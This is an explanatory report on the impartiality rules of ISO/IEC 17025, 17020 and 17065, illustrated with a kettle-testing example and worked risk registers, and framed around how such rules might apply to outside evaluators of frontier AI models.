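# Impartiality requirements in ISO/IEC 17025, 17020 and 17065, and their fit to evaluators of frontier AI

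## Testing, inspection, certification and the meaning of impartiality

Conformity assessment means showing whether a product, process, service or organisation meets stated requirements. Organisations that do this by testing, inspecting or certifying are called conformity assessment bodies. Three international standards set out how they should work: ISO/IEC 17025 for testing and calibration laboratories, ISO/IEC 17020 for inspection bodies, and ISO/IEC 17065 for bodies that certify products, processes and services. CASCO, a committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), develops the standards, and ISO publishes them jointly with its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). All three cover competence, consistent operation and impartiality. Impartiality means roughly that a body's conclusions follow from the evidence, regardless of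 what people with money or power at stake would prefer.

These rules developed around manufactured goods, but the problem they address is general. Developers, the companies that train frontier AI models, now bring in outside organisations to test those models or review their safety claims. Some of these AI evaluators depend on the developer for access, income or a place to work. Laboratories and inspectors have dealt with such dependence for decades, and the standards record which ties their industries decided to ban and which to tolerate.

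### One kettle through the chain

For example, a manufacturer may want to sell an electric kettle in several countries, where buyers and regulators want evidence that it will not burn or electrocute anyone. The manufacturer, as the client, sends samples to a laboratory, whose staff boil water, measure the temperature of the handle and the current leaking through the casing, and report the numbers. This is testing, which the vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 17000 (ISO, 2020) defines as determining one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure. The laboratory may add an opinion on whether the result meets a limit, but the work is still testing without one.

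Inspection produces a judgement of conformity. An inspector might visit the factory, take kettles off the line, and check whether the cord is properly anchored and the workmanship sound. ISO defines inspection as examining an object and determining whether it conforms to detailed requirements, such as a maximum handle temperature, or, "on the basis of professional judgement", to general ones, such as sound workmanship. Two honest inspectors can disagree about whether workmanship is sound, which makes it easier for a client to influence the result. Testing leaves less room for such influence, but a person still chooses the samples and decides when a doubtful run needs repeating.

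Certification produces an attestation, a formal statement that the kettle meets the requirements. The certification body does not have to test or inspect the kettle. Its staff can review the reports from the laboratory and the inspector, decide whether the evidence is sufficient, and issue a certificate. ISO treats review, decision and attestation as separate functions, which makes it possible to ask who performed each. After issuing the certificate, the body may carry out surveillance, in which it repeats parts of the assessment, and it can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the kettles get worse. A valid certificate gives the buyer assurance but is not in itself a legal guarantee.

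Accreditation is meant to give a regulator on another continent a reason to trust this laboratory and this certification body. An accreditation body, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom, DAkkS in Germany or NATA in Australia, sends assessors to examine the laboratory against ISO/IEC 17025 and the certification body against ISO/IEC 17065. If they pass, the accreditation body formally recognises their competence, impartiality and consistent operation. The recognition covers only specific activities, so a laboratory accredited for kettle tests cannot claim accreditation for testing car brakes. ISO lists government, contracts, market acceptance and scheme owners among the possible sources of an accreditation body's authority, so the body does not have to be part of the state. A scheme is the set of rules and procedures for assessing a particular kind of item.

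Accreditation bodies, in turn, check one another. According to NATA's *Opening Doors Worldwide*, peers evaluate each accreditation body against another standard, ISO/IEC 17011, and check whether the bodies it accredits comply with theirs. *The accreditation network*, from the Swiss economics ministry SECO, says that teams of experts from regional organisations carry out these evaluations. An accreditation body that passes can sign a mutual recognition arrangement, and the other signatories then treat reports and certificates issued under its accreditation as technically equivalent to those issued under their own.

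Until the end of 2025, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran these arrangements worldwide. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) took over from both on 1 January 2026. Little changed for the kettle manufacturer. The six regional cooperation bodies still support the peer evaluations, according to the launch statement (IAF, 2026), and laboratories and certification bodies that already used the ILAC and IAF marks may keep using them for now. Global ACI's *Newsletter* for November 2026 gives 1 May 2027 as the target date for a common mark.

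The arrangement is between accreditation bodies, so a regulator still has to choose to rely on it. Global ACI therefore wrote to regulators in April 2026 to explain how to cite the new arrangement in their rules (NATA, *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation*, 2026). Within this system, no authority sits above the accreditation bodies. They assess each other, and each benefits from the group's good reputation.

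### First, second and third parties

ISO also classifies assessments by the assessor's relation to the object being assessed. If a manufacturer tests its own kettle, that is a first-party activity. If a department store tests the kettle before ordering it, that is a second-party activity, because the store has a user's interest in the product. A third-party activity requires an assessor who is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product.

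ISO's definition of "third party" does not cover every outsider or everyone who acts for the public. A consultant who carries out an internal audit on the manufacturer's behalf and under its control performs a first-party activity, although the consultant works for a different firm. A consumer group that tests kettles counts as second-party, and so can a regulator implementing consumer protection law, because both represent users. Many people would nonetheless consider either of them independent.

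Of the three activities, only certification has to come from a third party. ISO calls a manufacturer's attestation of its own product a declaration, and has no special term for second-party attestation. The definitions of testing and inspection do not specify who does the work, so ISO (2017) describes ISO/IEC 17025 as applicable to all organisations performing laboratory activities, including a laboratory inside the kettle factory. Such a laboratory can seek accreditation, which would attest that the laboratory is impartial even though it is not independent of the manufacturer.

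### Impartiality without independence, and the reverse

ISO did not define impartiality or independence in its conformity assessment vocabulary until the 2020 edition. Impartiality is "objectivity with regard to the outcome of a conformity assessment activity", where objectivity means freedom from bias or freedom from conflicts of interest, according to a note. Independence is freedom "from the control or authority of another person or organization".

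The laboratory standard, ISO/IEC 17025, is three years older and has its own wording. *Impartiality*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reprints it. The standard defines impartiality as the "presence of objectivity", which means that conflicts of interest either do not exist or "are resolved so as not to adversely influence" the laboratory's later activities. If impartiality required the absence of every conflict, a laboratory that took a fee from a manufacturer with a product to sell could not be impartial. Under the 17025 wording, it can be, provided it has resolved the conflict. Whether it has done so is much harder to establish than whether a conflict exists.

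The 2012 certification standard, ISO/IEC 17065, uses nearly the same definition, but its list of terms that help convey what impartiality means begins with "independence", as the text reproduced in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Impartiality* shows. ISO/IEC 17025 adapted its definition from a related standard on certifying management systems, and the NIST entry records that "independence" was removed from the list. The entry gives no reason, but it is probably that ISO/IEC 17025 is open to laboratories owned by manufacturers, so it could hardly offer independence as another word for what it requires of them.

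In the kettle example, a laboratory could be impartial without being independent. Suppose the manufacturer's own laboratory measures a handle temperature two degrees over the limit. The head of the laboratory answers to the factory's owners, but records the failure, refuses to keep rerunning the test until the kettle passes, and holds up the shipment. An independent laboratory could also be biased. Suppose the samples go instead to an outside laboratory that shares no owner, director or premises with the manufacturer, but has the manufacturer as its largest customer. The engineer measures the same excess, attributes it to a draught in the room, and reports a pass.

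Independence has a practical advantage over impartiality because an outsider can check much of it on paper, using share registers, contracts and organisation charts that show who owns and directs whom. Impartiality is a quality of judgement, and an outsider mostly has to infer it from the safeguards around the people judging and from the occasional result that someone else can reproduce. Rules about structure therefore appeal even to people who care only about honest results. But structure is an imperfect proxy for impartiality. In the example of the two kettle laboratories, a rule that required independence would exclude the honest laboratory and admit the other.

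### The client pays

The kettle manufacturer usually chooses, contracts with and pays both the laboratory and the certification body. None of the three standards forbids this. ISO comes closest to addressing it in a note to its definitions of first, second and third party, where it tells readers not to confuse these terms with the legal parties to a contract. A laboratory under contract to the manufacturer can therefore carry out a third-party test of the manufacturer's kettle.

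The arrangement persists because the manufacturer holds the samples and drawings and gains most directly from access to the market. Kettle buyers would also benefit from the test, but there are millions of them and none has much reason to pay for it alone. The drawback is that a client that dislikes a result can take its next product elsewhere, and the laboratory knows this before testing begins.

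The standards treat that pressure as something to manage. In outline, a body has to identify the relationships and pressures that could bias its results (its impartiality risks), act on them, and not let commercial or financial pressure compromise its work. Accreditation adds an opposing incentive, because a laboratory that loses it also loses the recognition that made its reports worth buying. The strength of that incentive depends on the odds of detection. A laboratory that angers a client loses the client's fees at once, but the accreditation body may never learn about a problem as small as two degrees and a draught.

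Laboratories and certification bodies, in turn, pay the accreditation body that examines them, and UKAS's *Transition to the Global ACI MRA Mark* refers to them as customers.

Being paid to assess an object is different from having a stake in it. ISO's examples of first-party activities include those performed by the object's owners, investors and promoters. A laboratory can charge a manufacturer to test a kettle and still be a third party, but not if it has invested in the kettle, however scrupulous its engineers are.

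### Editions in force

The three standards are at different points in their revision cycles, and the differences affect which rules a body faces today.

| Standard | Bodies covered | Edition in force | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | 2017 | Current, with no sign of a revision under way |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | 2026, published 27 March 2026 | Three-year transition; accreditation to the 2012 edition ends on 27 March 2029 |
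| ISO/IEC 17065 | Bodies certifying products, processes and services | 2012 | Revision at final-draft stage |

The inspection standard has changed most. Its 2012 edition sorted inspection bodies into three independence categories, types A, B and C, and the 2026 edition has two, type A and type non-A. European Accreditation, the regional association of accreditation bodies, calls this the main change and expects it to reduce ambiguity. UKAS's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 transition arrangements* also describes the requirements on impartiality and independence as stronger than before. Under UKAS's timetable, new applicants in the United Kingdom will be assessed against the 2026 edition from 1 January 2027, and all assessments will use it from 1 January 2028. An AI evaluator that applied there next year for accreditation as an inspection body would be assessed against the new edition, while established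 inspection bodies may stay accredited to the old one until March 2029.

The new certification standard is late. DAkkS's *Upcoming publication of the revised accreditation standards* gave the first half of 2026 as the expected date, but the vote on the final draft had still not taken place in July, according to the Japanese Standards Association's briefing *令和8年度第2回ISO上層委員会報告会* (2026). ISO had at first planned to amend the 2012 text, then cancelled that project in favour of a consolidated new edition. The latest stage on record is from 28 August, when the German standards institute issued the draft for public comment, with a deadline of 28 October (DIN, 2026). ISO's catalogue still lists the old edition as the published one, with the status "to be revised" (ISO, 2012).

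The delay matters less than it might because the revision is narrow. JSA lists three changes: terms from the 2020 vocabulary, a replacement for clause 8.8 to match CASCO's common text, and updated references to other standards. The new vocabulary could alter the definition of impartiality, but none of the listed changes appears to rewrite the rules that protect it.

The evidence for ISO/IEC 17025 is weaker. JSA's round-up of recent revisions in July has no entry for it, but the round-up is incomplete. It also omits ISO/IEC 17067, the guidance on certification schemes, although the same briefing discusses that standard's revision at length. In any case, assessors currently examine laboratories against the 2017 edition of ISO/IEC 17025.

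## Testing laboratories: the continuing analysis of impartiality risks in ISO/IEC 17025

Clause 4.1 of ISO/IEC 17025 covers impartiality in five numbered paragraphs, totaling fewer than 130 words without the note. The clause does not list forbidden relationships, so how much protection it gives depends on how thoroughly the laboratory examines itself.

### The five paragraphs of clause 4.1

Clause 4.1.1 of ISO's *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017) requires a laboratory to work impartially, and to structure and manage its work to protect impartiality. If a sales manager at the kettle laboratory can edit test reports, the structure is at fault even if nobody has ever changed one. Clause 5.5 requires the laboratory to define its management structure, its place in any parent organisation, and the authority of everyone whose work affects results,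 all of which an outsider can check.

Clause 4.1.2 requires management to be "committed to impartiality". Commitment is hard to observe, so accreditation bodies look for a document. The French accreditation body, Cofrac, requires a written commitment in its *Exigences pour l'accréditation des laboratoires selon la norme NF EN ISO/IEC 17025:2017*. Its Italian counterpart, ACCREDIA (2022), does not accept a laboratory whose management has made no formal commitment. For example, the laboratory policy of Industeel (2023), a steelmaker in the ArcelorMittal group, names accreditation as a goal and promises to apply rules on independence, impartiality, integrity and confidentiality. Such a promise is easy to sign, but a tester can cite it when a production manager asks for a different result.

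Clause 4.1.3 makes the laboratory responsible for its own impartiality and forbids it to give way to commercial, financial or other pressure. The clause does not restrict clients, so if a manufacturer complains about a failed kettle, threatens to leave and does so, the laboratory has still complied as long as it keeps the result. A breach can be very hard to detect, because proving one requires knowing what the laboratory would have reported without the pressure. Clause 6.2.1 extends the duty to individuals, requiring everyone who could influence the work, including outside contractors, to act impartially.

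Clause 4.1.4 requires the laboratory to keep identifying risks to its impartiality, including those that arise from its activities, its relationships and the relationships of its staff. Clause 4.1.5 requires it to be able to demonstrate how it eliminates or minimises each risk identified. NATA's *ISO/IEC 17025:2017 Gap analysis* (2018) marks these two clauses as new in the 2017 edition and classes the changes to the other three in section 4.1 as editorial. The new clauses are part of a wider move to risk-based thinking, which ISO says in the standard's foreword allowed it to replace some prescriptive requirements with performance-based ones.

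Because the duty is continuous, a laboratory has to keep its analysis up to date. ACCREDIA expects an update after a merger or acquisition, even if the employees stay the same, and when the laboratory takes on new customers or activities. Cofrac requires laboratories to have some means of detecting and handling changes that affect impartiality. A laboratory that relies only on a yearly review could go months without noticing that a client's share of its revenue has doubled.

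### Where impartiality risks come from

A note to clause 4.1.4 lists nine sources of threatening relationships. For the kettle laboratory, they could look like this:

- **Ownership:** the kettle manufacturer holds shares in the laboratory.
- **Governance:** one of the manufacturer's directors sits on the laboratory's board.
- **Management:** the same person runs both firms.
- **Personnel:** a tester is married to a kettle designer.
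- **Shared resources:** the two firms use the same building, test rig or IT department.
- **Finances:** the laboratory owes the manufacturer money or lives mostly on its fees.
- **Contracts:** the manufacturer may withhold payment if it dislikes a report.
- **Marketing, including branding:** the laboratory advertises under the manufacturer's name.
- **Sales commissions and other inducements for referring customers:** an agent who earns a fee for each new client has a reason to promise an easy pass.

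The note ends with "etc.", so a laboratory cannot stop at nine.

Clause 4.1.4 adds that such relationships do not necessarily create a risk. This gives the laboratory considerable discretion, because it makes the first judgement about which relationships matter. ACCREDIA limits that discretion for laboratories that only do testing. Some of them conclude that they therefore have no impartiality risk, but ACCREDIA allows that conclusion only after they have done the analysis.

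The note tells a laboratory where to look but does not explain how a relationship turns into a biased result. ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2005), a drafting aid for the committees that write these standards, is more helpful here. It distinguishes six kinds of threat:

- **Self-interest**, such as over-dependence on a client's fees or fear of losing a job.
- **Self-review**, where a body evaluates the results of its own earlier design or consultancy work.
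- **Advocacy**, where a body takes sides in a dispute that involves its customer.
- **Over-familiarity**, where staff come to trust a client instead of seeking evidence.
- **Intimidation**, where staff fear a client or another interested party.
- **Competition**, for example between the company under assessment and an outside expert who takes part in assessing it.

Cofrac's *Recommandations pour la mise en œuvre de la norme NF EN ISO/IEC* passes almost the same list on to laboratories.

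Using the two lists together, the laboratory first maps its relationships. Cofrac suggests using organisation charts or lists of linked organisations and people to make the map complete. Cofrac's prompts cover parent companies, shareholders, other departments of the same organisation, regulators, clients, competitors and suppliers, as well as conflicts that staff declare. The laboratory then identifies which kind of threat each relationship could produce and at which step of the work. For example, a dominant client could influence the contract review, the handling of a doubtful measurement or the response to a complaint, and each needs a different safeguard. Finally, the laboratory records what it has done and what risk remains.

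Cofrac does not expect every laboratory to arrive at the same controls. It describes a private laboratory that has varied clients and a single owner with no other business, and contrasts it with four harder cases: a laboratory with only one client, one inside a company, one that shares a shareholder with a client, and one whose complex ownership changes often.

### What has to be in writing

Clause 4.1 requires the laboratory to identify risks to its impartiality and be able to demonstrate its response. It does not mention a register, a procedure or any other document, so the laboratory could in principle do both orally. The documentation requirements come from clause 8, which covers the management system. As NATA summarises them, the laboratory must document policies that address impartiality, keep records that show it meets the standard, and record the results of its risk identification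 as an input to management reviews. A laboratory that already runs an ISO 9001 quality system can meet the intent of these requirements through that system.

ISO/IEC 17025 is less strict about risk management in general. *Risk in ISO/IEC 17025:2017*, by the Canadian accreditation body CALA, cites a note under clause 8.5.2 that says laboratories need not use formal risk-management methods or document a risk-management process. ANSI, the US standards institute, says laboratories may handle impartiality risks in this informal way too. But CALA warns that, as an accreditation body, it still needs objective evidence that a laboratory is considering its risks. It suggests a table listing each risk, its probability and the actions taken, but says the standard does not require this simplified risk register.

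A laboratory can therefore choose the form of its analysis, but it needs a written record of it. Registers are the usual choice because a single table can serve as the record, the input to the management review and the demonstration under clause 4.1.5. Cofrac also mentions meeting minutes, declarations of interest and the handling of corrective actions as ways to identify risks, and those might be enough for a small laboratory.

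### Rules that ISO left out

Clause 4.1 has no independence categories like those for inspection bodies, and no committee of interested parties like those certification bodies may use. It does not limit the share of revenue that can come from one client, or require a laboratory to be separate from the manufacturer whose products it tests. Clause 5.1 lets a laboratory be a defined part of a larger legal entity, so a kettle manufacturer's own laboratory can qualify for accreditation.

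ISO had stricter wording available than it used in clause 4.1. Its 2005 drafting aid divided impartiality requirements into obligatory text, which committees had to use unless they could justify leaving it out, and recommended text for committees that wanted more detail. Clause 4.1 reproduces the obligatory text almost word for word. The recommended text included a ban on providing design or consultancy services for the same object and customer, a mechanism for involving stakeholders in a balanced way, and a rule that the people who decide on conformity must differ from those who did the testing. It also included a waiting period, with two years as the example, before former employees of a customer could assess that customer's products. None of these provisions appears in clause 4.1. According to DIN's *Revision of the common elements in CASCO standards*, an internal procedure replaced the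 drafting aid in 2014 and kept the division between obligatory and recommended elements, so the committee that wrote the 2017 edition probably had a similar choice.

The likely reason is again that the standard is open to manufacturers' own laboratories. A ban on testing anything designed by the same legal entity would exclude nearly all of them.

A revenue cap would be easy to check, but a specialist laboratory might have no way to comply in a market with only three or four manufacturers. A cap would also miss a laboratory that treats ten equal clients leniently because it fears losing any of them. But without a cap, there is no level of dependence at which a laboratory has to stop, and the same clause applies whether it earns 20% of its revenue from one client or all of it.

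### ACCREDIA's 40 situations

ACCREDIA's recommendations on interpreting the clause are much more detailed than the clause itself. ACCREDIA's Steering and Guarantee Committee approved them in September 2022 to harmonise how assessors check laboratories. They list 40 situations and give, for each, the related requirement in the standard, the type of conflict, the checks to perform and whether the situation is admissible. The following situations are among the most relevant to dependence on a client or owner.

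| Situation | Admissible? | What ACCREDIA expects or checks |
|---|---|---|
| Some customers supply a significant share of revenue | Yes | A risk analysis; assessors check how the laboratory manages customers, for example its timelines |
| The laboratory's owner is its main client | Yes | A risk assessment of the ownership structure |
| An in-house laboratory tests only for its own company | Yes, outside construction products law | A risk assessment; independence from production, for example on the organisation chart |
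| An in-house laboratory also tests for other companies | Yes, outside construction products law | The same, plus procedures for outside customers' samples, such as anonymity |
| The head of an in-house laboratory reports to the production manager | No | Organisation chart and job descriptions |
| The head of an in-house laboratory, or a tester, also works in the department that makes the samples | No | Organisation chart and job descriptions |
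| One person performs tests and issues the reports | Yes | Supervision, a high degree of automation or systematic checks |
| A testing laboratory uses a customer's equipment | No | Contracts and rules on use |
| The laboratory has not identified its impartiality risks | No | Records of the management review |

ACCREDIA refuses only about a dozen of the 40 situations outright. Five of those refusals concern a missing commitment or a missing, incomplete or outdated analysis, so a laboratory could fix these problems without ending any relationship. ACCREDIA accepts most of the remaining situations if the laboratory has analysed the risk, and it often requires a specific safeguard as well.

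ACCREDIA tolerates ties between companies more readily than ties within the chain of command. A manufacturer may own the laboratory, but its production manager may not supervise the laboratory's head. ACCREDIA does not explain the difference, but it makes practical sense. The production manager has a shipment waiting on the test and would have day-to-day authority over the person responsible for the result. A shareholder usually has less interest in any single product and fewer chances to interfere.

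ACCREDIA generally accepts in-house laboratories, but not for work under the European Union's Construction Products Regulation (CPR). It makes the same distinction for several other conflicts of interest. ACCREDIA accepts a risk analysis when accreditation is voluntary but prohibits the relationship where the law relies on the result, even though the text of clause 4.1 is the same in both cases.

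ACCREDIA is stricter than the standard on equipment. Clause 6.4.2 allows a laboratory to use equipment outside its permanent control if the equipment meets the standard's requirements, but ACCREDIA tells testing laboratories that this is not admissible, giving customers' equipment as an example. ACCREDIA adds very little on revenue, since it does not define a "significant" share or specify what the risk analysis has to achieve. These are the recommendations of one national body, and assessors elsewhere may read the standard differently.

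### A worked register

In this invented example, the outside laboratory that tests the kettles has 12 employees and earns 55% of its revenue from the kettle manufacturer. The owner handles sales, and two engineers test kettles. If jobs are proportional to revenue, six or seven of the 12 depend on this client. A careful risk register might look like this.

| Source | How it could bias a result | Safeguard | Evidence kept | What remains |
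|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finances: 55% of revenue from one client | Staff read doubtful results the client's way to keep the account | Pass/fail rule agreed before testing; no bonus for keeping the client; search for other clients | Contract reviews, pay policy, quarterly revenue shares | The client can still leave, and six or seven jobs with it |
| Contracts: the client asks for repeat tests after a failure | Staff repeat the test until the kettle passes | Every repeat needs a written technical reason, and the report includes every run | Log of repeats, raw data | A plausible but wrong reason |
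| Management: the owner sells the service and signs the reports | The person negotiating a renewal softens a failure | The technical manager signs this client's reports, and the owner cannot edit them | Signing authorisations, access logs | The owner employs the technical manager |
| Personnel: one engineer has tested this client's kettles for six years | The engineer trusts the client's explanations | The engineers alternate, and each repeats the other's close results without seeing the first figure | Rota, paired results | Both engineers know the client and its kettles |
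| Personnel: a technician's spouse designs kettles for the client | The technician favours the spouse's work | The technician does no work for this client | Annual declarations, job records | Ties that staff do not declare |
| Shared resources: the client lends a test rig | The client's settings favour its kettles | The laboratory returns the rig and buys its own | Purchase and calibration records | Nothing from this source |
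| Sales commission: an agent earns a fee for each new customer | The agent promises easy passes | The laboratory ends the commission | Record of the ended contract | Customers who came because of such a promise |
| Ownership: no client holds shares | None found | A check every year and after any sale of shares | Extracts from the share register | A future sale |

The safeguards for the rig, the commission and the technician's spouse either remove the relationship or keep it separate from the test. An assessor can confirm from a few documents that the laboratory has put them in place. The line on ownership lists no risk, but it shows that the laboratory checked for one, as ACCREDIA expects.

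The safeguards on repeats, signatures and familiarity leave the relationship in place but make bias harder to hide. Suppose an engineer measures a handle temperature two degrees over the limit and is inclined to blame a draught. The laboratory has already agreed a decision rule with the client, as the standard requires when a client wants a statement of conformity. The rule fixes how measurement uncertainty counts towards a pass or a fail, so the engineer cannot invent a tolerance afterwards. To blame the draught, the engineer has to give a written reason and have the test run again, and the report has to include both figures. The other engineer also repeats the test without knowing the first result. If the client later persuades the laboratory to amend the report, the standard requires the new version to identify the change clearly. The excuse could still succeed if both engineers accept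 it, but someone else could check the records.

If the laboratory runs 200 tests a year for this client and ten come out close to the limit, repeating a random sample of 20 would cover only one of those ten on average. Repeating just the ten takes half the work and covers every case in which a small adjustment could change the outcome, provided the first engineer records the close result honestly. Hiding the client's name on samples would achieve less. If the main client's share of samples matches its share of revenue, a tester who assumes that every sample comes from that client is right 55% of the time without looking at the kettle.

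The first line differs from the others in that the register mostly just records the dependence. The agreed pass/fail rule and the pay policy limit how the pressure can affect results, but only new clients would reduce the pressure itself. To cut the manufacturer's share from 55% to 30% without losing any of its work, the laboratory would have to grow its other business to almost three times its present size. Few 12-person firms can do that between two management reviews.

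This dependence also weakens the other safeguards. The technical manager who signs the reports, the engineer who repeats the tests and whoever keeps the log are all paid from the same account, so several of the controls could fail together, even though the table lists eight separate risks. A laboratory this small also has little room to separate roles when it handles complaints. The standard requires someone who was not involved in the original work to communicate or approve the outcome of a complaint, and NATA notes that a one-person laboratory would have to bring in an outsider. This laboratory has 12 employees and can find someone on staff, but if both engineers worked on the kettle, that person may be the owner who sells to the client.

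The laboratory could still satisfy clause 4.1.5. It has to demonstrate how it eliminates or minimises each risk, but ISO does not specify how low a minimised risk must be. According to European Accreditation's *Question on impartiality*, an assessor who thought the laboratory had underrated the 55% would also need proof of an effect on impartiality before raising a finding.

As a stronger safeguard, the laboratory could send borderline results to another laboratory for a blind repeat by someone whose job does not depend on the manufacturer. It could also negotiate a contract of several years with a minimum fee that the client cannot cut after a failed test. The manufacturer would still supply 55% of revenue, but it could no longer punish a single bad result by withdrawing its work at once. The first measure would require fees to the other laboratory and the second would require concessions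 to the client. Clause 4.1 leaves it to the laboratory to decide whether to adopt either one.

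## Certification bodies: prohibited activities and the impartiality committee in ISO/IEC 17065

Once the kettle manufacturer has the laboratory's report, it can apply to a certification body. ISO gives these bodies less discretion than it gives laboratories. Clause 4.2 of ISO/IEC 17065 bans some activities regardless of the body's risk analysis, and clause 5.2 requires an arrangement for outsiders to comment on the body's impartiality.

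### Duties shared with laboratories

Clause 4.2 gives certification bodies almost the same general duties as laboratories, including the list of nine sources of risk. IECEx's *Check List for Certification Bodies* (2014) reproduces these duties for use across the IEC's own certification systems. According to a note, identifying risks does not imply risk assessments of the kind described in ISO 31000, ISO's general guidance on risk management.

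The certification standard adds some disclosure requirements. Under clause 4.2.4, the body has to tell the mechanism for safeguarding impartiality (clause 5.2) what risks it has found and what it has done about them. Clause 4.6 requires it to tell anyone who asks how it obtains financial support and, in general terms, what it charges. A buyer could learn from this that the body depends on clients' fees, but the body does not have to reveal that one client pays 55% of them. Under clause 6.1.3, everyone involved in certification has to sign a commitment to declare past and present ties to the suppliers or designers of the products they will handle, and the body has to use these declarations when it looks for risks.

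IAS's *Product Certification Agencies Accreditation Program Newsletter* (2025), from a US accreditation body, describes a certification body that had documented its impartiality risks but could not show what it had done to eliminate or minimise them. IAS counts this among its most frequent findings under the standard but gives no figures, so the share of bodies affected is unknown.

### Activities that clause 4.2 forbids

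Under clause 4.2.6, a certification body may never design, manufacture, install, distribute or maintain a product it certifies, and it may never offer or provide consultancy to its clients. Parallel bans cover certified processes and services. If the scheme includes an evaluation of the client's management system, the body also may not advise on that system or carry out the client's internal audits. The bans are mostly meant to stop people from reviewing their own work. For example, an engineer who chose the plastic for a product's handle should not later judge whether the handle stays cool enough.

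"Consultancy" has a narrower meaning in ISO/IEC 17065 than in everyday use. IAS's *ISO/IEC 17065 Sample Checklist* defines it as participation in designing, manufacturing, installing, maintaining or distributing a product that is certified or due to be certified. A public course on electrical safety probably falls outside this definition, because the teacher doesn't help design any particular product. A note to clause 4.2.6 also lets the certification body explain its findings and clarify requirements. Staff can therefore tell a manufacturer that a kettle's handle was two degrees too hot and which requirement sets the limit. They would be taking part in the design if they also recommended a different plastic, which could easily happen in the same phone call.

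If an AI evaluator certified models, reporting that a safeguard fails against certain prompts would probably count as explaining a finding, while helping the developer rebuild the safeguard would be consultancy.

The table applies clause 4.2 to some situations that a body certifying kettles might face.

| Situation | Position under clause 4.2 |
|---|---|
| The body's own engineers helped design the kettle | Forbidden |
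| A subsidiary under the body's control sells design advice to the body's clients | Forbidden |
| A sister company outside the body's control sells the same advice | Possible, if it does not compromise impartiality and the two keep their staff apart in management, review and decisions |
| An employee explains to the client why the kettle failed | Allowed |
| The body's website says certification is faster with a named consultancy | Forbidden |
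| A reviewer helped design the kettle in an earlier job | Forbidden until a waiting period ends |

The ban does not apply to the sister company because clause 4.2.6 covers only the certification body, the rest of its legal entity and the entities under its control. Clauses 4.2.7 and 4.2.8 cover other related companies and require the body to ensure that their activities do not compromise its impartiality. If a related company makes the product or provides consultancy, the body's managers, reviewers and decision-makers may not take part in that company's activities, and the company's staff may not help manage the body, review evidence or decide on certificates.

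A kettle manufacturer probably could not set up a separate company to certify its own kettles, because certification is defined as a third-party activity. DIN (2025) concludes in its abstract of the standard that the bodies carrying it out are "therefore independent", and a company that the manufacturer owns would be hard to describe that way. Read alone, these two clauses might allow the arrangement, provided the two companies kept their staff apart. ISO thus relies on a definition to exclude the most obvious conflict, while clause 4.2 spells out much smaller ones.

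### The waiting period and the testers it leaves out

Under clause 4.2.10, a person who has provided consultancy on a product may not review it or decide on its certification "within a period specified by the certification body". The clause does not set the length. A note says that bodies often use two years and that the period should be long enough to protect the review or decision. A scheme can fix the period instead. A body that chose six months would not break a numerical rule, but it would have to justify the choice.

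The restriction in clause 4.2.10 applies to specific products. An engineer who leaves a manufacturer after designing a kettle has to wait before reviewing that kettle, but could review the manufacturer's toaster immediately. ISO's 2005 drafting aid suggested a broader rule, under which former employees would wait before assessing any of their old employer's products. Under the published standard, the certification body has to analyse the engineer's loyalty to former colleagues as a risk, but that loyalty doesn't automatically disqualify the engineer.

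The rules on related companies and former consultants apply only to managers, reviewers and decision-makers, so they also leave out the people who test or inspect the product. For testers and inspectors, notes refer to clause 6 and to the standards for laboratories and inspection bodies. Clause 6.2.2.2 allows a certification body to outsource testing to a body that is not independent, such as a client's own laboratory. The certification body must manage the work in a way that gives confidence in the results, keep records that justify that confidence, and take responsibility for whatever it outsources.

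A kettle certificate can therefore be based on measurements from the manufacturer's own laboratory. If a tester there explains away a failure and reports only the repeat test, even a careful reviewer at the certification body would see a pass and approve the kettle. Separating the reviewer from the manufacturer protects the review from bias, but the test results may already be biased when the reviewer receives them.

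### What the mechanism does

Clause 5.2 requires every certification body to have a "mechanism for safeguarding its impartiality". A committee appears only in a note, as one possible form of this mechanism. A certification body could set up its own committee or share one with other bodies. A scheme owner, a government authority or an equivalent party could run it instead. One mechanism can serve several schemes.

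The mechanism provides input on the body's impartiality policies, on any tendency to let commercial considerations interfere with impartial certification, and on other matters that affect confidence, including openness. A2LA, another US accreditation body, illustrates the commercial concern with a certification body that charges an "expedite fee" for faster decisions. The mechanism's members conclude that this arrangement does not safeguard impartiality. A2LA does not explain why, but a reviewer working to a paid deadline has less time to question a doubtful result, and a client who has paid extra may expect a favourable decision. In another A2LA example, a laboratory that the body relies on is found to have issued fraudulent reports, and the members consider the damage to trust.

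The mechanism's basic role is to advise the certification body. It does not approve certificates, although the body can let it take part in decisions if that does not undermine its main task.

The certification body has to identify and invite the "significantly interested parties", and document how it ensures that they have balanced representation, with no single interest predominating. According to ISO's note, these parties can include clients, clients' customers, manufacturers, suppliers, users, technical experts, trade associations, regulators and consumer organisations. One representative of each can be enough, and a narrow scheme may involve fewer interests.

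Consumer organisations may decline invitations to join the committee because they have small staffs and many committees asking for their time. A2LA reads clause 5.2.4 as acknowledging that balance may be impossible in some cases, although the body must keep looking for participants. But the clause says only that "every interest cannot be represented". Clause 5.2.2 contains no exception to the requirement for balance, so a body whose invitations are all declined still does not meet it.

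Some certification bodies apparently do not invite outside parties to join the committee. Another frequent finding in the IAS newsletter is a committee of two people, both from inside the certification body but from different operational sectors. IAS found no evidence that the body had considered or invited clients, regulators or consumer representatives. ISO counts all of a body's personnel, internal or external, as one interest, so both members represented the same interest.

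European Accreditation considered it "quite unlikely" that a single person could serve as the whole impartiality mechanism (*Question 43.9 ISO/IEC 17065 Cl. 5.2.1 Person Mechanism for Impartiality*, March 2022). It added that one individual may not speak for several important parties, even with the authority to do so. This rules out appointing a respected retired official to represent everyone.

### From committee to consultation

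The equivalent rule for bodies that certify management systems, such as a company's quality system, has become looser. ISO/IEC 17021:2011 provided for a committee for safeguarding impartiality. Its successor, ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015, instead requires the body to identify appropriate interested parties and consult them on matters affecting impartiality. A note mentions the committee as "one way" of doing so, according to European Accreditation's *Competence criteria and evaluation for members of committee for safeguarding impartiality* (2025). The consultation must still be balanced, with no single interest predominating.

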